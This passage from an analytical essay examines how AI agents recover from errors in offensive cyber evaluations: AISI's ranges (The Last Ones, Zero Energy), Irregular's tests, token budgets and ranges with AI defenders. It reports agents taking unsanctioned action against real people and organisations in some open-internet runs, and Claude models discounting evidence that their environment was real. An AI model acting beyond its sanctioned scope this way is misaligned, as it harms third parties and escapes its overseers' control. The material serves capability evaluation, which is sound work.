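| Found the value, helpful message | 95.4% | 79.1% |
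| Found the value, uninformative message | 65.5% | 98.9% |
| Completed the task, helpful message | 94.3% | 30.8% |
| Completed the task, uninformative message | 64.4% | 44.0% |
| Completed the task after finding the value, all three conditions | 97.6% | 36.1% |

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two messages led to different results on 32 of 87 matched instances, and the helpful message did better on 29 of those. A split this uneven is very unlikely to be chance, so confusion about the services was a cause of the older model's failures. The helpful message had a somewhat smaller benefit compared with no message, raising the share of runs that found the value from 72.2% to 95.6%.

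The same information harmed Gemini 3.7 Flash's performance. The messages led to different results on 20 of 91 instances, and the model did better with the uninformative message on 19 of them. This newer model hardly needed help finding the value but usually failed afterwards. The informative message may also have lowered its final success rate, but the evidence for that is weaker (p = 0.08).

These comparisons establish the message's average effect, but not its effect in any particular run. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) could identify the effect of a recovery step on individual runs of household tasks. They continued each run from the same saved moment with and without the step, and the model always chose its most likely next word, so a difference between the two endings shows that the step rescued or harmed the run. The average effect is the rescue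 rate minus the harm rate, so it is the same for a step that rescues 10% of runs and harms 8% as for one that rescues 2% and harms none. In the reuse study, the paired runs were separate from the beginning, and some would probably have ended differently even with the same message.

### What this means for prediction

The main cause of failure changed between model generations even though the task stayed the same. With the uninformative message, the older model found the value in 65.5% of runs and completed 98% of those. The newer one found it in 98.9% of runs and completed about 44% of those. If the older model had always found the value and its completion rate after finding it had stayed the same, its success rate would have risen from 64% to about 98%. Always finding the value would have added less than half a percentage point to the newer model's success rate.

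A test of how well models find information could therefore predict success on this task well among models like Gemini 2.5 Flash, but hardly at all among models like Gemini 3.7 Flash. If skill at locating faults carries over to finding information on a target, repair scores might also have predicted success on this task for one generation but not the next. This is a conjecture, but because it is possible, evaluators should not assume that a correlation measured on older models still holds.

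The newer model's low score is surprising because it is strong at coding. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that it scored 65.3% on DeepSWE, a test of long software engineering tasks, compared with 48.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The newer model is almost certainly a better coder than Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet it completed fewer runs of the reuse task. If it failed because it lacked the ability, this would be good evidence against predicting hacking success from coding ability, but the study does not determine why it failed.

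One possibility is that the model refused to use the value to gain access. Google DeepMind says the model shipped with updated safeguards against cyber misuse. The model usually found the value, so it was not refusing the whole task from the start.

The study's limit of 1,024 tokens per response may also have mattered. The study ran the models through OpenRouter, which provides access to many companies' models. OpenRouter's *Reasoning Tokens* explains that reasoning usually counts towards this limit, so a model that reasons for too long can return an empty reply. Google's developer page, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, lists low, medium and high levels of reasoning but no minimal setting. The model found the value despite the limit, but later steps may have required more reasoning. Rerunning the task with a higher limit, and counting refusals and empty replies, would help separate these explanations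 from a real weakness at reusing information.

Even a real weakness on the reuse task might not reflect poor recovery. The task measures whether an agent can find a value, keep track of it and use it later, so an agent could fail by forgetting the value without meeting an obstacle that required a change of plan. The two tasks designed to test adaptation produced no useful comparison, and the researchers tried them only on Gemini 2.5 models.

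Small samples are another reason for caution. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the value in 6 of its first 15 runs (40%), but in about 73% of the later runs without a message. The results for Strategy Recovery and Ambiguous-Outcome Adaptation come from 30 and 20 runs, so they could be similarly unrepresentative. All the tasks are also small and artificial, which makes causes easier to isolate, but the same bottlenecks may not appear in longer attacks. Every model tested came from Google's Gemini family.

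The study did not measure repair skill, and published scores are a poor substitute. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash* explains that the company's scaffold for SWE-bench Verified makes several attempts and uses the model's judgement to score them. Such a score would reflect the selection method as well as the model's repair skill, whereas each hacking run was a single attempt. Even if repair scores were comparable, the main experiment covers only two models, and a rank correlation between two models can only be 1 or −1 unless there is a tie.

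## Attacks on whole simulated networks

Cyber ranges test a whole attack, so they resemble real operations more closely than small, purpose-built tasks do, but they make it harder to tell why a run succeeded or failed. AISI's ranges show how fast models have improved at long attacks, but its headline results are counts of completed runs and steps.

### The Last Ones

In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model had completed it before. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

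The number of steps is only a rough guide to how much of the attack an agent carried out. Before Mythos Preview, the best single run had also reached 22 steps, or 69% of the total. AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or about 43% of the work. (The April post puts the human time for the whole attack at 20 hours.)

The Decoder reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the first version. With so few runs, the difference could be chance. If it was real, it could still reflect fewer errors rather than better recovery. If all 32 steps were equally hard, the chance of getting stuck at any given step would have fallen from 3.7% to 1.6%, but either fewer errors or better recovery could explain that drop. The assumption of equal difficulty is crude, since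 it predicts an average of 18 steps for the first version, and AISI observed 22.

*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, AISI's range with an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version had failed to complete it. AISI warned that this earlier failure did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. This is another case of a model failing before it reached the part of the test that would have measured the skill in question.

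Neither range had active defenders or penalized the models for actions that would have set off an alert. AISI had known about this problem for some time. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* gives CTFs' poor representation of defensive monitoring as one reason for moving beyond them.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, the range with no deliberately planted way in, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. AISI spent five months on it and expected it to stay difficult for much longer than it did.

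The table combines AISI's results with the medians in Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

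Success rates don't distinguish the two Astra models. Even 12 successes out of 12 leave some doubt about reliability, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of that result. But the newer model took about a third as long and cost about 40% as much. It may have made fewer errors or abandoned bad ideas sooner, or it may just generate text faster and use fewer tokens on the same work.

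The most direct sign of recovery is AISI's description of how the models worked. According to the technical report that Zorz quotes, the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools. Constantin (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Some of those hypotheses were presumably wrong, and an agent that drops a wrong one and still reaches the goal has recovered from a false belief about the target. Repairing a tool is the part of hacking that most resembles program repair. But the description doesn't specify how many hypotheses failed, how long the models held on to them, or how often a broken tool was the obstacle.

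GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, even though Shen and colleagues reported a 97.3% patch score for it on SEC-bench. A score that high left almost no room for the patch test to measure whatever improved between Sol and the two Astra models. AISI commented that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

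### What Zero Energy left out

Zero Energy's most important omission for measuring recovery is a security team. Its machines had automated protection, but no person or AI system was watching for intrusions and responding to them. A failed experiment therefore used up the agent's time and tokens but seldom had other consequences.

Suppose two agents eventually correct all their mistakes and score 100% on an undefended range, but one makes 10 mistakes and the other makes 50. If each mistake on a defended network had a 5% chance of triggering a response that ends the intrusion, the first agent would have about a 60% chance of reaching its goal (0.95¹⁰) and the second about 8% (0.95⁵⁰).

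AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released versions. Disabling the safeguards makes the test a better measure of ability, because refusals can't be mistaken for failures to recover.

A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They still had no login details, but they skipped some of the work of breaking in and any errors they would have made doing it. Thesis9 reports that the next version of the range will test starts from outside and inside the network separately, which should show how much the mistake helped.

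The network was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud services or real users. A small network has fewer ways in but also fewer false leads. Zorz lists further concessions, including a Windows security feature that AISI turned off for technical reasons, software patches from before September 2026, and a single narrow goal.

Thesis9 reports that the models had no internet access. This probably made recovery harder, because an agent that met an unfamiliar system could not look up its documentation. It also prevented agents from succeeding by finding a published answer, as sometimes happened in the CTF studies.

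In other evaluations in 2026, agents did act on real systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge with open internet access in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic found that Claude models in its own incidents had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A test that scores only task completion would not penalise the models for being wrong about where they were.

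### Single tasks and long scenarios

The testing company Irregular worked with OpenAI to assess GPT-6 Astra on a wider range of problems. One set contains well-defined single tasks, another long attack scenarios, and a third, FrontierCyber, uses current commercial and open-source products with no planted flaws. The table gives average success rates, in per cent, from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

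| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: attacking a simulated network | 94 | 100 |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85 | 100 |
| Single tasks: evasion | 51 | 52 |
| Long scenarios | 27 | 59 |
| FrontierCyber: easy | 14 | 63 |
| FrontierCyber: medium | 15 | 30 |
| FrontierCyber: hard | 17 | 39 |
| FrontierCyber: elite | 0 | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on two kinds of single task but failed 41% of its runs on long scenarios. Irregular says these scenarios test "planning, adaptation, and recovery from intermediate failures", but it publishes only the overall success rate, so recovery can't be separated from the other two. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, CAIBench, for the general point that results on isolated tasks don't reliably predict success in a whole operation.

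The scenarios that GPT-6 Astra sometimes solved would be the best place to look for recovery. It succeeded at least once on 9 of the 10, which puts its average success rate on those nine at about 66%. In the other third of runs, it failed at something it was evidently able to do. Missing knowledge is less likely to explain these failures than failures on a scenario it never solves, so comparing the successful and failed runs could show whether the failed runs contained more errors or just fewer corrections.

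Evasion, meaning avoiding or getting past defences, was the one area where the newer model was no better. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 single tasks at least once, and since it never failed in the other two areas, the two tasks it never solved must both be in evasion. An average over so few tasks can easily hide a change in either direction. But if evasion stayed level while the other areas improved, success on undefended ranges is becoming a worse guide to success on defended ones.

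Irregular also reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with the Zero Energy result, especially because OpenAI defines its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability partly in terms of attacks on hardened targets, and AISI said its results supported a Critical rating for both Astra models. I suspect the reports mostly differ in what they mean by "hardened". Zero Energy was hardened compared with The Last Ones, but it ran with at least one standard protection turned off and nobody responding to the attack.

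### Larger budgets

Both ranges and single tasks give higher scores when the agent has more tokens to spend. On The Last Ones, AISI found that average progress rises by roughly the same number of steps each time the budget is multiplied by a fixed amount, or

$$S(T) \approx S(T_0) + b\,\log_{10}(T/T_0)$$

where S is the average number of steps completed, T is the token budget, T₀ is a reference budget and b is the gain from a tenfold increase. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million, so b is about 6. AISI saw no sign of a plateau within that range. Mythos Preview was also still gaining at 100 million tokens, which means that some of its seven failed runs may have stopped while the agent was still making progress.

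More tokens give an agent more chances to correct itself, but also more time for steps it would have got right anyway, and the curve can't separate these two effects. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that two evaluations with similar curves may offer very different opportunities for recovery.

Their own experiments show how the rules of a test create or remove those opportunities. In the main experiment, on software, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, they gave six models up to 30 million tokens per run and let them submit answers repeatedly. Once a run's working memory passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced earlier turns with the model's own summary. After that, a model could use what it had learned from an early mistake only if the summary included it. The scaffold also ended a run after three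 equivalent submissions in a row, which saves money but prevents anyone from seeing whether a stuck model would have changed its approach.

Telling models whether each submission was correct made more difference on the repair benchmark SWE-Bench Pro and the general knowledge test than on the other tests. The models evidently relied on the evaluator's feedback to learn that a fix was wrong. In the hacking tests that McFadyen and colleagues reanalysed, models learned whether they had completed the task but got no signal about partial progress, so an agent 20 steps into The Last Ones had to judge for itself whether its latest step had worked.

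McFadyen and colleagues also compared spending a budget on one long run with splitting it between several shorter ones. Splitting helped most on question-and-answer tests and least in environments where the model's changes persisted during the run. This is consistent with agents often recovering from errors, which would make continuing a partly successful attempt worth more on long tasks than starting again. But splitting may also have helped less because the shorter runs ended before long tasks could be finished.

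Budgets also affect comparisons between models. The newer models in the study gained more from large budgets, so a test with a small budget can hide improvements that appear when agents have time to recover from errors.

### Ranges with active defenders

*Autonomous Adversary* calls agents' performance under responsive countermeasures a critical gap in current knowledge. Two studies from 2026 have begun to fill this gap by putting AI defenders on the network. In the first, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran the same simulated networks with and without defenders, using Opus 4.6 as the attacker. The table shows how many flags the attacker captured in 60 minutes.

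| Defence | Network with 6 machines (6 flags) | Network with 30 machines (30 flags) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20 |
| One agent on one machine | 4 | 18 to 21 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One agent controlling every machine | 0 | 0 |

The zeros are weak evidence that agents can't adapt to a defender. On the larger network, the successful defenders had made every server unreachable, so no change of plan could have helped. A real company could not defend itself this way for long, because its staff need the servers. The defenders also had administrator access to the machines, and with a 60-minute limit, any long delay makes the attack fail.

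The results for a single defended machine are more informative. On the small network, the attacker went through an undefended machine and still captured four flags. Its first flag took 38 or 53 minutes, depending on which model was defending, compared with 29 minutes without a defence. The attacker may have recovered by trying the defended machine first and then changing its plan. It may also have started with the undefended one, in which case it had nothing to recover from. The flag count would be the same either way.

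A defender can also detect an attack quickly and still fail to stop it. On a larger commercial range, a small defending model detected the attack ten times as fast as Opus 4.6 did. It then locked itself out and failed to change the passwords, and the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. An attacker's score on a defended range therefore depends partly on how well the defender recovers from its own mistakes.

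The second study, *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), ran 20 experiments with active defenders and recorded how long the attacker went undetected. Opus 4.6 was again the attacker. All ten attacks on a simulated company network succeeded, compromising between 2 and 12 machines, while all ten on a simulated military network failed or ended in stalemate. Neither the choice of defending model nor the attacker's instructions changed this pattern, so a recovery rate measured on either network might depend more on the network than on the agent.

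On the military network, the attackers ran out of workable approaches and scanned the same systems repeatedly, much like the repetition in traces of other failed runs. Balassone and colleagues argue that longer sessions would not have helped, because both sides had settled into a fixed state well before the end. I doubt this, because the sessions gave the attacker about five and a half hours, while in the team's earlier work an AI attacker with no opponent needed about 48 cumulative hours to take over a military range completely. Lack of time may therefore have contributed to some of the ten failures as much as the defender or poor adaptation did.

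Both studies are already dated, because Opus 4.6 completed only half the steps on The Last Ones on average and GPT-6.2 Astra is far stronger. The obvious next test is to run the newer models against active defenders. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) calls for such evaluations, but points out that they are much more complex to build and that their results depend on the defenders' skill. An attacker's score against one team might not hold against another.

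Their own study shows two more ways a success can give a false impression of recovery. They had Claude Code attempt CTF challenges that people using chatbots had mostly failed in 2025, and it solved each one in under an hour. However, a person sometimes stepped in when a process hung, so the agent did not do all of the recovering itself. In one case, a model also used progress that another model had left on the target. This saved time and money, whereas agents in the Letta experiment did worse when they inherited another model's failed run.

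Records of each run would help evaluators spot both problems. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges, collects such records along with outcomes and checks success against evidence from the target. In its tests, some agents altered their attacks to get past defences on individual machines, a kind of adaptation that a final score can't show. On a defended range, the records could also show which of the agent's errors the defender noticed.
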